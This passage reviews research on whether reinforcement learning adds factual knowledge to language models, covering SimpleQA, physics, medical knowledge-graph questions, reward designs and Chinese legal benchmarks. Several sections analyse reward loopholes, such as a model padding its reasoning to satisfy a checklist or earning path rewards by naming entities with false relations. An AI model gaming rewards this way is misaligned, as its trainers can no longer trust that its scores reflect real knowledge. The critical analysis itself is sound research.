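Reinforcement learning did not improve overall accuracy on SimpleQA. After training, Llama answered about 15 fewer of the 2,192 test questions correctly, OLMo answered 17 more and Qwen answered 6 fewer, a net loss of about four correct answers in more than 6,500 attempts.

Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on SimpleQA mainly to scarce rewards, since the untrained models answered only 4–5% of its questions correctly. The smaller training set may also have contributed, with 2,000 questions compared with 10,000 for Natural Questions. But the models also failed to improve on SimpleQA after training on other sets, where they earned plenty of rewards and clearly learned to recall facts better. If they had stored many SimpleQA answers, better recall should have helped them answer more of its questions. Missing facts therefore seem a more likely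 explanation than scarce rewards alone, which fits the high rate of encoding failures that Calderon and colleagues found in small models on WikiProfile.

This case most resembles a specialist asking a small model about an uncommon disease. The answer is a single obscure fact that the model has probably never stored, and training on 2,000 similar questions doesn't help it answer a new one.

The much larger DeepSeek model that Guo and colleagues trained did improve on SimpleQA after reinforcement learning, probably because it had stored far more of the answers.

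### When the model reasons before answering

Most reasoning models write a chain of thought even for factual questions. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-20b on this kind of recall, using TriviaQA questions and groups of eight rollouts. They tested it on TriviaQA and four other datasets.

They scored most answers in two ways. *Exact match* requires the whole answer to match a reference answer, apart from minor differences such as capitalization. For *extracted recall*, GPT-5 mini picks out a single answer from the model's response, and a program checks whether that answer contains the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Canberra", the response "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would fail on exact match but pass on extracted recall.

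| Test | Exact match before (%) | Exact match after (%) | Extracted recall before (%) | Extracted recall after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 | 63.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 | 18.2 | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA, questions needing several facts | 7.5 | 17.0 | 25.5 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 27.1 points, but extracted recall rose by only 9.9. The other 17.2 points came from putting answers in the required form. Training encouraged this change because the reward was 1 for an exact match but only 0.5 for a longer answer that contained the right one.

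The 9.9-point gain is better evidence that the model recalls more. Ma and Hewitt also fine-tuned the original model on its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, which raised extracted recall to 63.8%. This fine-tuning therefore produced a little over a third of the improvement, and continuing to sample and score new answers during training produced the rest.

Gains were smaller on questions from other sources, at 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, a 20-billion-parameter model improved by only 0.6 points even though it reasoned before answering, and the increase wasn't statistically significant.

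The trained model's reasoning was slightly longer than the original's, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, but Ma and Hewitt couldn't say clearly how it had improved. Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have* reproduces some of the reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considers Rabindranath Tagore, then settles on "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model writes "Rudyard Kipling" almost at once. When asked which country the Manuel M. Torres Dam is in, the original model places it in South Africa. The trained model tries Mexico, considers Yucatán, and then correctly recalls that the dam is on the Grijalva River in Chiapas.

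The dam example resembles the priming that Gekhman and colleagues describe, since the model mentions related places before deciding. The Kipling example doesn't, because it contains hardly any reasoning. In that case, training may simply have made the right name more likely to come first, an effect Yang and colleagues also found without a chain of thought.

### Misremembered physics

*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to reverse what researchers often assume, which is that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model facts while reinforcement learning teaches it how to solve problems. Problems in quantum field theory, the branch of physics that describes particles and their interactions, require both long calculations and knowledge of facts such as how particular matrices behave.

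The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on easy problems that larger models had written. The model had to write each answer as a short program, which a grader ran on several inputs and compared with a reference solution. In a separate run, they fine-tuned the same starting model on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's correct solutions to the same problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

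| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New easy problems | 39.4 | 54.1 | 58.4 |
| Medium problems | 26.7 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Problems from textbooks and lecture notes | 8.8 | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| Problems from research papers | 19.1 | 25.0 | 19.5 |

Fine-tuning worked better on problems like those used in training, and reinforcement learning worked better on problems written by people. Woodward and colleagues then used gpt-oss-120b to classify the errors in wrong solutions as factual, mathematical, logical or mistakes in turning the solution into a program. One factual error was claiming that the square of the matrix γ⁵ is minus the identity matrix, when it is the identity. One mathematical error was expanding (2*x* − 1)² as *x*² − 2*x* + 1.

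On the 20 problems that improved most under reinforcement learning, serious factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per wrong solution, while other kinds of error stayed about as frequent. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the training mainly corrected the model's knowledge of physics.

The comparison with fine-tuning makes this less surprising. Ten problems were among the 20 most improved under both methods.

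| Ten shared problems | Before | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 721 | 240 | 214 |
| Factual errors per wrong solution | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Mathematical errors per wrong solution | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Both methods changed the mix of errors in nearly the same way, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is especially good at reducing factual errors. Under reinforcement learning, factual errors fell by about 83% and mathematical errors by about 57%, calculated by multiplying the error rates by the number of wrong solutions. Mathematical errors became more common per wrong solution because factual errors fell faster.

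The factual category also includes misreading the problem and contradicting an earlier result, and a model could make fewer of both errors by reading more carefully, without learning any physics. Before classifying errors, the researchers removed passages where the model had abandoned an approach or corrected itself. The model's successful solutions averaged 20.6 self-corrections after reinforcement learning, up from 12.9. If the model still misremembered the square of γ⁵ but then corrected the mistake, the analysis would count one fewer factual error.

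Even so, the γ⁵ example shows how rewards could correct a factual error. Suppose the model writes the right sign in 60% of its solutions and the wrong one in 40%. Solutions with the right sign are rewarded more often, so training makes that sign more common. The same would happen if the model had no information about the sign and chose each one half the time. In that case, training would have added a new fact to the model.

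This works because there are only two possible signs, so the model can produce the right matrix by chance. The same matrix also appears in many problems, so learning it on one helps with others. The anterior ethmoidal artery also has only a few plausible origins, but few medical questions depend on knowing the right one. An obscure drug's side effect may be one of hundreds of possibilities and appear in only one training question.

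### What an improvement in knowledge can mean

Claims that reinforcement learning "improves knowledge" can refer to several changes, which need different tests.

| What training changed | What a test would show |
|---|---|
| The form of the answer | Exact match rises, but careful human marking finds little difference |
| How easily the model recalls a stored fact | Accuracy rises on facts kept out of training, and the original model could already complete a passage containing them |
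| How readily it writes doubtful claims | A larger share of its claims are true, but it makes fewer of them |
| Its answer to one training question | It gets that question right but fails a reworded or reversed version |
| Its knowledge of a fact used in many problems | It gets new problems right, although the original model could not complete a passage containing the fact |

A rise in the Knowledge Index like the one Wu and colleagues found after reinforcement learning could come from the second or third row. Yang and colleagues provide good evidence for easier recall, though answer form also had some effect on their results. They didn't use a completion test, so they can't tell how many of the recovered answers were stored facts rather than better guesses. Questions about the birthdays of invented people would be a useful control, because a model can't have stored the answers and any gain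 would have to come from guessing or answer form.

In the last two rows, reinforcement learning adds a fact to the weights, but neither is a practical way to teach medicine. A pharmacology textbook states in one sentence that cisplatin harms hearing. A model that had never learned this could discover it from rewards, but only by correctly naming cisplatin in a rollout, and probably only after many such questions.

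## Training domain knowledge into the model alongside reinforcement learning

A developer can also supply the facts a model lacks instead of waiting for them to appear in a rollout. The facts can go into a training stage before reinforcement learning, the questions used for reinforcement learning, or the reward.

### Facts taught before reinforcement learning

A developer can teach pharmacology by continued pretraining on textbook chapters, or by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on questions and answers based on them. But answering the bladder question requires joining two facts, one linking hearing loss to cisplatin and one linking cisplatin to DNA. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can join newly learned facts. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters,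 on short questions drawn from a biomedical database and an academic one. In one example, the training questions covered two facts, that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the genes that the embryo expresses.

Most of the facts were new to the models, which correctly answered 4–6% of a sample of the direct questions before training. These are three models' scores on the biomedical facts after training, in percent.

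| Model | Direct questions | Two-fact questions | Two-fact questions, reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 39.0 |

The models could state nearly every fact but failed to combine them, a problem Dai and colleagues call the Knowing–Using Gap. The models memorised the facts in a few passes through the data, but learned to combine them much later or not at all. The gap also tended to widen as the researchers taught the models more facts, so it may be a serious problem in a field as large as medicine.

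Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Many genes besides IGFBP3 are active in an embryo, so a model could name a drug that targets one of the others and get no credit.

The last column matters more for reasoning models. A model that writes "IGFBP3" before its answer turns one hard question into two easy ones, and this tripled the 7B model's score. None of the six was a reasoning model, so one trained with reinforcement learning might close more of the gap. But reasoning step by step hurt on questions about what two drugs have in common, where the 7B model's score fell from 77.4% to 39.8%.

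### Moving a fact from one layer to another

A model may fail to combine facts because one of them becomes available only in a layer after those that combine facts.

Dai and colleagues tested this using a method they call self-patching. They ran a question the model got wrong and saved the model's representation of the word "embryo" at one layer. They then ran the question again, replaced the word's representation at a different layer with the saved one, and let the model finish. They repeated this for every pair of layers after every pass through the training data. The procedure uses only the model's own representations, so if the answer becomes correct, the model must already have held the information.

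The 7B model's score on two-fact questions rose from 12.4% to 50.4% with the most effective placement. Patching in the representation of an unrelated fact raised it only to 19.4%, so random disturbance doesn't explain most of the gain. The best placements moved a representation from an early or late layer into a middle one.

Extra computation may explain part of the gain from moving a late representation back to the middle, because the representation passes through the layers in between a second time. It can't explain all of it, since Dai and colleagues found that moving early representations forward to the middle also works, even though this skips layers. The scores are upper limits, since the researchers chose the placement after seeing which worked best.

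They then built the repair into the fine-tuning. For the tokens that name the entity, they added a penalty for any difference between the middle layer's representation and the late layer's:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{middle}} - h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

The late layer stays fixed while the middle layer moves towards it. With λ set to 1, this method nearly doubled the two-fact scores of two Qwen models and raised those of two Llama models by about a fifth, without harming their recall of the facts. If the Qwen models started near the scores in the table, they would still get about four in five questions wrong.

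The experiment's controls show that the models got better at using the facts. The models didn't know the facts beforehand, could state them afterwards, and improved at combining them while their recall stayed the same.

### Earth science before satellite images

If a model learns the facts first, reinforcement learning might then teach it to use them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Text Before Vision* with questions about very large satellite and aerial images. The training images average about 8,400 pixels per side, and the relevant object may fill only a tiny part of the image. Reinforcement learning taught a Qwen vision model to zoom in on parts of the image before answering.

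The researchers trained models on the same set of difficult image questions using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning or both. SFT alone worked better than reinforcement learning alone, and using both worked best. They suggest that a model new to such images rarely reaches a right answer during reinforcement learning.

They also added 148,777 text-only questions and answers to the SFT stage, which language models had written from Earth science textbooks and papers. To test whether the subject made a difference, they replaced this text with other material. All the runs below also used image questions in both stages. The untrained model scored 47.36%, or 85.75% with 32 attempts.

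| Material added to SFT | Accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earth science text with worked reasoning | 60.40 | 96.25 |
| Earth science text, answers only | 54.49 | 95.75 |
| Image questions with worked reasoning | 49.33 | 93.97 |
| Mathematics with worked reasoning | 46.98 | 90.87 |

The mathematics run is a good control. If the text helped only by giving the model practice at reasoning, mathematics should have helped too, but it left the model about where it started. Training on Earth science answers without any reasoning scored 7.5 points higher than training on mathematics with reasoning. The subject clearly matters, though some of the 13-point difference between the top and bottom rows may be because the mathematics harmed performance. A run with no SFT, trained only on general image questions with the zoom tool, reached 50.01%.

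The control separates the effect of Earth science content from that of reasoning practice, but it doesn't show whether the text taught the model new facts or helped it recall facts it had already learned. To find out, Wang and colleagues would need to ask the model about those facts before training. To test fully whether the order of training matters, they would also have to train the model on the text after reinforcement learning, not just move the image questions between stages.

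When the model had neither the domain material nor the zoom tool, reinforcement learning on general image questions alone lowered its accuracy from 47.36% to 36.63%.

### From a knowledge graph to exam questions

Medicine has far fewer questions with checkable answers than mathematics. One way to make more is from a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two things by a relation, such as "aspirin – may treat – heart attack". A chain of entries can be turned into a question that takes several steps to answer.

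In *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025) made 24,000 medical questions this way, using a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, which medical experts curate. A program picks a starting point, favouring those it has used least, and follows one to three links at random. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turns the chain into a patient case with four answer options, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same chain, writes out the reasoning. Two language models then check the result, and the question is kept only if both approve it.

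One chain in their test set runs from pulmonary alveolar microlithiasis, a disease in which tiny stones fill the lungs, to pulmonary hypertension, and then to nitric oxide as a treatment. The corresponding question is which therapy is best for a 35-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, sand-like patches on his scan and high pressure in the artery to his lungs. It does not name the disease or the hypertension. The answer marked correct is sildenafil, which is not in the chain, and nitric oxide is not among the options. Sildenafil strengthens the effect of nitric oxide, so the connection makes sense, but it came from the language model rather than the graph.

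Dedhia and colleagues trained on these questions using SFT alone. Their base model, QwQ-32B, had already gone through reinforcement learning elsewhere. They compared three sets of questions at equal compute: 8,000 one-link questions seen 24 times, 16,000 questions of up to two links seen 12 times, and 24,000 of up to three links seen eight times. The largest set gave the best results in most of the 15 disease categories, so variety and longer chains together helped more than repetition. The comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of chain length, since the larger sets also cover more of the graph.

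### Adding reinforcement learning to the graph questions

In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) used 24,660 questions from the same pipeline to compare stages of training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained directly with reinforcement learning did better than the untrained model but worse than one given SFT on the full set. The reinforcement learning run with 5,000 questions did better than the one with all 24,660. Thapa and colleagues had also found reinforcement learning weak without fine-tuning first.

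Kansal and Jha split 24,660 training questions for a 14B model, using 19,660 for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The model answered 83.62% of 3,675 graph test questions correctly, compared with 75.95% for a model that used all 24,660 for SFT. They didn't match the computation used to train the two models, though, and GRPO's repeated sampling requires more.

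Whether the gain shows better use of facts depends on what the training and test questions share, and the two papers describe this differently. Dedhia and colleagues removed a training question if its whole chain appeared in the test, but let the two sets share single links so that models could learn the individual facts. Kansal and Jha say that no chain or entity appears in both sets. If the sets share single links, SFT may have taught facts that the test needs, and reinforcement learning may have taught the model to join them. If they share no entities, SFT can't have taught the tested facts, so the gain must come from recall or from skill at this type of question.

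Kansal and Jha take their results on long chains as evidence of joining. Their model trained on chains of up to three links but did best on the 225 test questions with five links, where it scored 89.33% and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But a model that had to get every step right should do worse on longer chains. With a 95% chance of getting each step right, it would get all five right only 77% of the time. The rise in accuracy suggests that many of the long questions have shortcuts.

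Some of the questions are also medically odd. One describes a man with a tumour of the small intestine, low levels of antibodies, and normal levels of two proteins in the complement system, which is part of the immune system. Yet the answer marked correct gives an overactive complement system as part of the cause. A frontier model could lose marks on such a question by answering as a doctor would, while a model trained on the same graph has learned the links the question writer had in mind. Dedhia and colleagues kept chains of more than three links out of training because these often pass through weak or meaningless relations.

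### From plain text to questions with a blank

Few subjects have a knowledge graph that experts built by hand. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, build theirs automatically from ordinary text, including rice-farming pages, legal questions and answers, and Chinese medical encyclopedias. They then turn it into fill-in-the-blank questions, such as one about CMT2C, an inherited nerve disease that can paralyse the vocal cords and diaphragm.

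| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| A language model picks out entities and relations from the text | It links CMT2C, the gene TRPV4 and the protein that the gene encodes |
| A program takes three linked entities and hides one | It hides TRPV4 |
| A language model writes a passage with a blank | Mutations in a gene on chromosome 12q23-24 cause CMT2C, and the passage leaves out the gene's name |
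| A language model writes a checklist for the reasoning | Seven yes-or-no items, such as whether the reasoning gives the gene's location |
| The model in training reasons and answers | A program compares its answer with "TRPV4" |
| A 7B model marks the reasoning against the checklist | It might pass five items of the seven |

Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *p* be the share of checklist items passed. The reward is

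$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6c + c\,p$$

where the format is worth up to 0.75. With five of seven items passed, a correct answer in the right format earns 0.75 + 6 + 0.71 = 7.46. A wrong answer earns at most 0.75, however good its reasoning looks. When the researchers paid for reasoning regardless of the answer, the model wrote ever longer text to satisfy the checklist, and its score on a Chinese version of MedQA fell from 78.45% to 72.18%.

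These are the main results for the 3B Qwen model, in percent. SeedBench tests knowledge of agriculture. The first row shows Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, which was not trained on the domain texts. The other models started from the plain pretrained model.

| Training | SeedBench | LawBench | MedQA (Chinese) | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's instruction tuning | 45.67 | 42.39 | 73.01 | 66.40 | 85.05 |
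| SFT on the blanks and answers | 41.38 | 30.97 | 54.12 | 14.80 | 20.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 61.58 | 37.97 | 75.86 | 42.40 | 72.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, answers and checklist | 62.82 | 43.27 | 78.45 | 65.20 | 84.17 |

SFT did very badly. Its training examples went straight from question to short answer, so the model learned not to reason first, and its performance collapsed in school mathematics as well as medicine. It may have memorised many of the facts but been unable to use them. SFT with worked reasoning, as in the graph experiments, would have been a fairer comparison.

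Training with the checklist scored 1 to 5 points higher than reinforcement learning on answers alone in the three fields, and 23 points higher on MATH-500. A checklist about nerve diseases can't teach algebra, so it must have preserved a general habit of reasoning in full. Most items in the TRPV4 checklist also repeat details already in the question, such as the chromosome, so a model can pass them by restating the question.

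The Llama results measure the overall gain more cleanly, because training started from the same instruction-tuned models used for comparison. The 3B model's score rose from 55.22% to 68.16% on the Chinese MedQA and from 30.36% to 35.50% on LawBench. The 8B model gained about 4 and 5 points, respectively.

These gains probably reflect better recall or use of facts. The training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards a question when every sampled answer earns the same reward. Once the model has learned the format, this removes the questions it never gets right, including those whose answers it doesn't know. The model could still learn some facts that appear in the questions by repeating them in its reasoning. Yuan and colleagues checked that the training questions share little text with the tests, but this can't show whether the model knew the answers beforehand.

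Training on the domains did little harm to performance on other tasks. The trained 7B Qwen model scored 88.67% on GSM8K, compared with 91.51% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, but it scored nearly 6 points higher on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Making the data with a 72B model took about 282 GPU hours, most of them spent building the graph. Using a 7B model instead lowered the Chinese MedQA score by less than 2 points.

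It is less clear how far a graph built this way can be trusted. Two doctoral students checked 200 entities and 200 relations against the source text and found 97% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations consistent with it. When a language model was used as the judge, measured extraction accuracy was only 73% for entities and 81% for relations. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes extraction by language models as still too unreliable for rigorous work in specialist fields, though it also promotes a different method.

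The multiple-choice approach can produce bad questions, as it did when Yuan and colleagues reconstructed it with an automatically built graph. One question, about a farmer who wants more nitrogen fixation in his rice fields, has "Rat Neuronal NO Synthase" as its correct answer. Models trained on such questions did worse than those trained on the blanks. In medicine, for example, the 7B Qwen model averaged 75% with the questions and 83% with the blanks. But Dedhia and colleagues had used a graph curated by experts, so these results are better evidence against the automatic graph than against their method.

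### Rewards for naming the right things

A reward can also carry knowledge. Kansal and Jha reward a model for mentioning the entities on the chain behind each question. Let *f* be the share of the chain's words that appear in the reasoning. The reward for the chain, before a deduction for repetition, is

$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\left(1.2f + 0.3\,m,\; 1.5\right)$$

where *m* is 1 if the reasoning matches at least two parts of the chain and 0 otherwise. A correct answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1.

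The entities in the chain "diabetes mellitus – predisposes to – kidney diseases – causes – anemia" contain five words. Reasoning that mentions diabetes, kidney and anemia covers 60% of them and earns 1.02. Including the reward for the answer, the total is 1.12 if the answer is right and 0.02 if it is wrong. A wrong answer whose reasoning mentions all five words scores 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a right answer whose reasoning mentions none. The reward also doesn't depend on the relations, so a model could write that diabetes mellitus prevents kidney diseases and anemia and still get the full reward for the chain.

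Even so, such a reward gives the model more information than a score for the final answer. If every sampled answer is wrong, those that mention kidney disease still score higher than the rest. Of the reward combinations Kansal and Jha tried, this reward plus the score for the answer worked best. The chain reward could in principle teach the model a new link, provided the model sometimes mentions the right entity. Their main result can't show whether it did, because it compares a model trained with the chain reward to an SFT-only model that had no reinforcement learning stage.

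### Rewards for true statements

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) checks whole statements instead of words. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into short claims, and a smaller model decides whether matching Wikipedia articles support each one. A correct answer earns 2 points regardless of how factual the reasoning is. A wrong answer earns −1, plus a reward that grows with the number of supported claims and reaches its maximum of 1 point at 15 claims, so six supported claims raise the total to −0.6. Yuan and colleagues do the reverse and reward good reasoning only when the answer is right.

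A reward that counts true claims also has a weakness, because it doesn't penalize false ones. Reasoning with 15 true statements and 15 invented ones gets the same reward as reasoning with only the 15 true ones.

Ren and colleagues trained two 7B reasoning models after a short supervised fine-tuning stage on 1,798 answers written by DeepSeek-R1. These results, in percent, are for the Qwen model distilled from R1. All trained versions also had a reward for format.

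| Training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | 11.17 | 34.34 | 16.67 |
| Rewards for facts and answers, no SFT | 1.34 | 11.00 | 34.34 | 6.67 |
| SFT, then no other reward | 3.73 | 14.37 | 35.86 | 16.67 |
| SFT, then a reward for facts | 6.16 | 14.60 | 35.86 | 13.33 |
| SFT, then rewards for facts and answers | 4.56 | 13.90 | 37.37 | 13.33 |

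Most of the improvement on the two factual tests came without the reward for facts. With SFT and only the format reward, the model's score rose from 1.92% to 3.73% on SimpleQA, and on the Chinese version it did better than with the full method. The strongest evidence for the factual reward is that adding it after SFT raised the SimpleQA score from 3.73% to 6.16%. Without SFT, however, adding it to the format reward lowered the score from 2.36% to 1.55%, so its effect isn't consistent. The other model, Skywork-OR1, fell from 5.19% to 4.58% on SimpleQA after the full training.

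Few of the gains can come from new facts, because the SFT examples and the test questions come from different sources, and a few thousand training questions can't cover much of what SimpleQA asks. The model may have become better at recalling facts it already knew, or it may have changed which questions it attempts. The researchers calculated SimpleQA accuracy only on attempted questions, so a model that declines questions it would get wrong scores higher without recalling anything more. Reporting correct answers as a share of all questions would distinguish these two explanations.

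The decline in mathematics is hard to judge. The 2025 invitational exam has 30 problems, so the fall from 16.67% to 13.33% is a difference of one problem. In the run without SFT, the score fell by three problems.

### Rewards for knowing one's limits

A different method with the same name, *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), trains a model to classify consistently which tasks it can do, without adding or checking facts. The model generates tasks that it labels feasible or infeasible for itself, then classifies each one eight times. The reward is the share of classifications that agree with the majority, so a task classified as feasible seven times out of eight gives a reward of 0.875.

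This rewards agreement rather than correctness. A model that always answers that it can recite the dose of an obscure drug gets full marks without ever producing the dose. The models also learned that agreement was easy on tasks that contained certain phrases or were very easy or very hard, so the researchers had to filter these tasks out.

The abstract reports relative gains of up to 28% in accuracy. On tasks that the models had generated themselves, Llama-3.1-8B's consistency rose from 33.56% to 42.99%, or about 9 points, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose by about the same amount. The models also gained 6 to 7 points in F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, on SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions. This is better evidence that their judgements improved as well as becoming more consistent.

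None of this adds knowledge or improves recall. The unanswerable questions in SelfAware have no answer at all, so they differ from questions whose answers the model never learned. Showing that the method helps in medicine would require asking the models medical questions and checking whether they decline the ones they would otherwise get wrong. Kale and Dhami also compared the trained models only with the untrained ones, so the results don't show whether a simpler method, such as fine-tuning on examples of refusals, would have done as well.

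### Tracing where a gain comes from

Researchers could also use invented facts to separate the effects that these methods mix together. They could invent several hundred drugs, each with a mechanism and a side effect, then put some in the SFT text, put others only in the reinforcement learning questions, and leave the rest out of training. Ordinary medical questions would make up the rest of both stages.

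| Where the invented drug appears | What a gain during reinforcement learning would show |
|---|---|
| SFT text only, tested with direct questions | Better recall of facts learned in SFT |
| SFT text only, tested with two-fact questions | Better use of those facts, if scores on direct questions stay the same |
| Reinforcement learning questions only | New facts learned from rewards |
| Neither | Better guessing, or familiarity with the form of the questions |

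The same drugs would allow a fair test of whether the order of training matters. One model would train on the text first and then with reinforcement learning, another would do the reverse, and a third would alternate between the two in blocks. All three would use the same questions and the same total computation. Kansal and Jha held only the questions constant, and Dedhia and colleagues held only the computation constant.

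## Errors of knowledge and errors of application in law

A legal rule applies only in one place and between certain dates, whereas the way a drug such as cisplatin works doesn't vary by country or date. A model can therefore learn a legal rule word for word and still answer wrongly if the legislature has since replaced the rule or another jurisdiction's law governs the case.

A sample answer in *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concerns a couple who married in Macau, one from Macau and the other from mainland China. They had agreed that Macau was their home and that they would share all their property. Macau law therefore governs even a mainland flat that one of them bought before the wedding, and treats it as belonging to both. A model that applied mainland rules because the flat is on the mainland would start from the wrong law.

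### One rule in two versions

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced several earlier statutes. Suppose a woman died in 2019 with no spouse, children or living parents. Her sister survived her, but her brother had died earlier, leaving a daughter. The family is still arguing over the estate in 2023, and someone asks a model whether the niece inherits.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two inheritance provisions. Article 1128 of the Civil Code lets the child of a dead brother or sister inherit in the parent's place. Article 11 of the earlier Succession Law gave that right only to descendants of the deceased's own children.

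| Version | What the niece gets | What the sister gets |
|---|---|---|
| Succession Law, Article 11 | Nothing | Everything |
| Civil Code, Article 1128 | Her father's half | Half |

The governing version normally depends on when the event happened, not on when the court hears the case. Exceptions exist, such as when a new provision fills a gap in the old law, but none applies here. The woman died in 2019, so the sister inherits everything. A model that cites Article 1128 uses the wrong version of the right rule and gives half the estate to someone with no claim to it.

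The mistake could be an error of knowledge, if the model never learned Article 11, or an error of application, if it learned both versions but failed to identify which one governs a death in 2019.

### Known versions, wrongly applied

Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the older statutes and half citing the Code. A model reads the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and lists the laws that apply. The court's own citations are the answer key. The score for a case is

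$$\frac{\text{laws that the model and the court both list, in the same version}}{\text{laws that either of them lists, in any version}}$$

If the court applied the old Contract Law and the old Security Law, but the model lists the old Contract Law and the Code's rules on security, the score is 0.5.

The researchers tested nine models on four random samples, each with 100 new-law cases and 100 old-law cases. All nine scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the Code where an earlier statute governed.

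To find out whether the models lacked the knowledge, Huang and colleagues gave them two short tests. In the first, the models read the text of a provision and had to say whether it came from the Code or the earlier statute. They got 88–100% of the 50 questions right. The second had 16 questions on the rules for choosing between old and new law, and every model scored above 80%.

The researchers then changed the instructions for the old-law cases to remind the model to consider when events happened and whether a law applies retroactively, but they didn't give a rule for choosing which law to apply. These are the results for five of the models, all with reasoning on.

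| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law cases with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.843 | 0.135 | 0.474 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.237 | 0.416 |

A reminder can't teach a model the Succession Law, so these models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed. The short tests are weaker evidence, because the models only had to recognize the right answer from two options, and the instructions included a reminder that the subject was old and new law.

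The reminder may also have improved the models' judgement less than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues tried it only on old-law cases. A model that became readier to cite old statutes in general would improve on those cases and get worse on new-law ones, and the experiment wouldn't show the decline. Results for newer models, tested without the reminder, make this a real concern. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol from no reasoning to medium reasoning raised its score on old-law cases from 0.124 to 0.410 but lowered its score on new-law cases from 0.788 to 0.682. The gain is larger than the loss, so the model did choose better overall, but some of the improvement on old-law cases came from a shift that made it worse on new-law ones.

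Claude Opus 5.5 has the same weakness, with 0.323 on old-law cases and 0.717 on new-law ones at its highest setting.

More reasoning doesn't reliably fix the problem. Without the reminder, Qwen3-30B scored 0.292 on old-law cases when it answered directly and 0.020 when it reasoned first. With the reminder, it scored 0.264 when it answered directly and 0.350 when it reasoned first. Huang and colleagues also found that the rank correlation between old-law scores and scores on a coding benchmark was 0.19 without the reminder and 0.70 with it. They take this as a sign that general reasoning ability helps once the model checks the dates. The comparison covers only five models, each with and without reasoning, so it mostly shows that reasoning modes benefit more from the reminder than direct answers do.

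### Missing provisions in case analyses

Shi and colleagues tested models on tasks closer to a lawyer's work. Their benchmark has 850 tasks, 750 of which ask the model to analyze a practical case. The prompt gives the facts but not the law, and the model has to quote the provisions it relies on. Legal experts wrote a marking scheme for each case, and Gemini 3 Pro marked the answers. These are some of the scores for case analysis, in percent.

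| Model | Conclusion | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.82 | 83.61 | 65.49 | 53.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.93 | 88.26 | 60.38 | 48.59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.03 | 77.79 | 65.00 | 46.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.52 | 90.97 | 62.75 | 45.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.56 | 82.89 | 61.64 | 43.27 |

Statutes were the weakest of the four parts for all 24 models. Shi and colleagues examined 200 low-scoring analyses from six models. All six left out core provisions, and all but DeepSeek-V3.2 cited repealed or outdated versions. They report that GPT-5.2 often did both, and that Gemini 3 had serious problems with missing provisions and gaps in its reasoning. They single out the GPT models for citing outdated law, although their table shows the same error in Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi.

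That table records whether each kind of error appeared in a model's answers, but not how often, so the 200 cases can't show whether missing provisions caused more failures than bad reasoning did.

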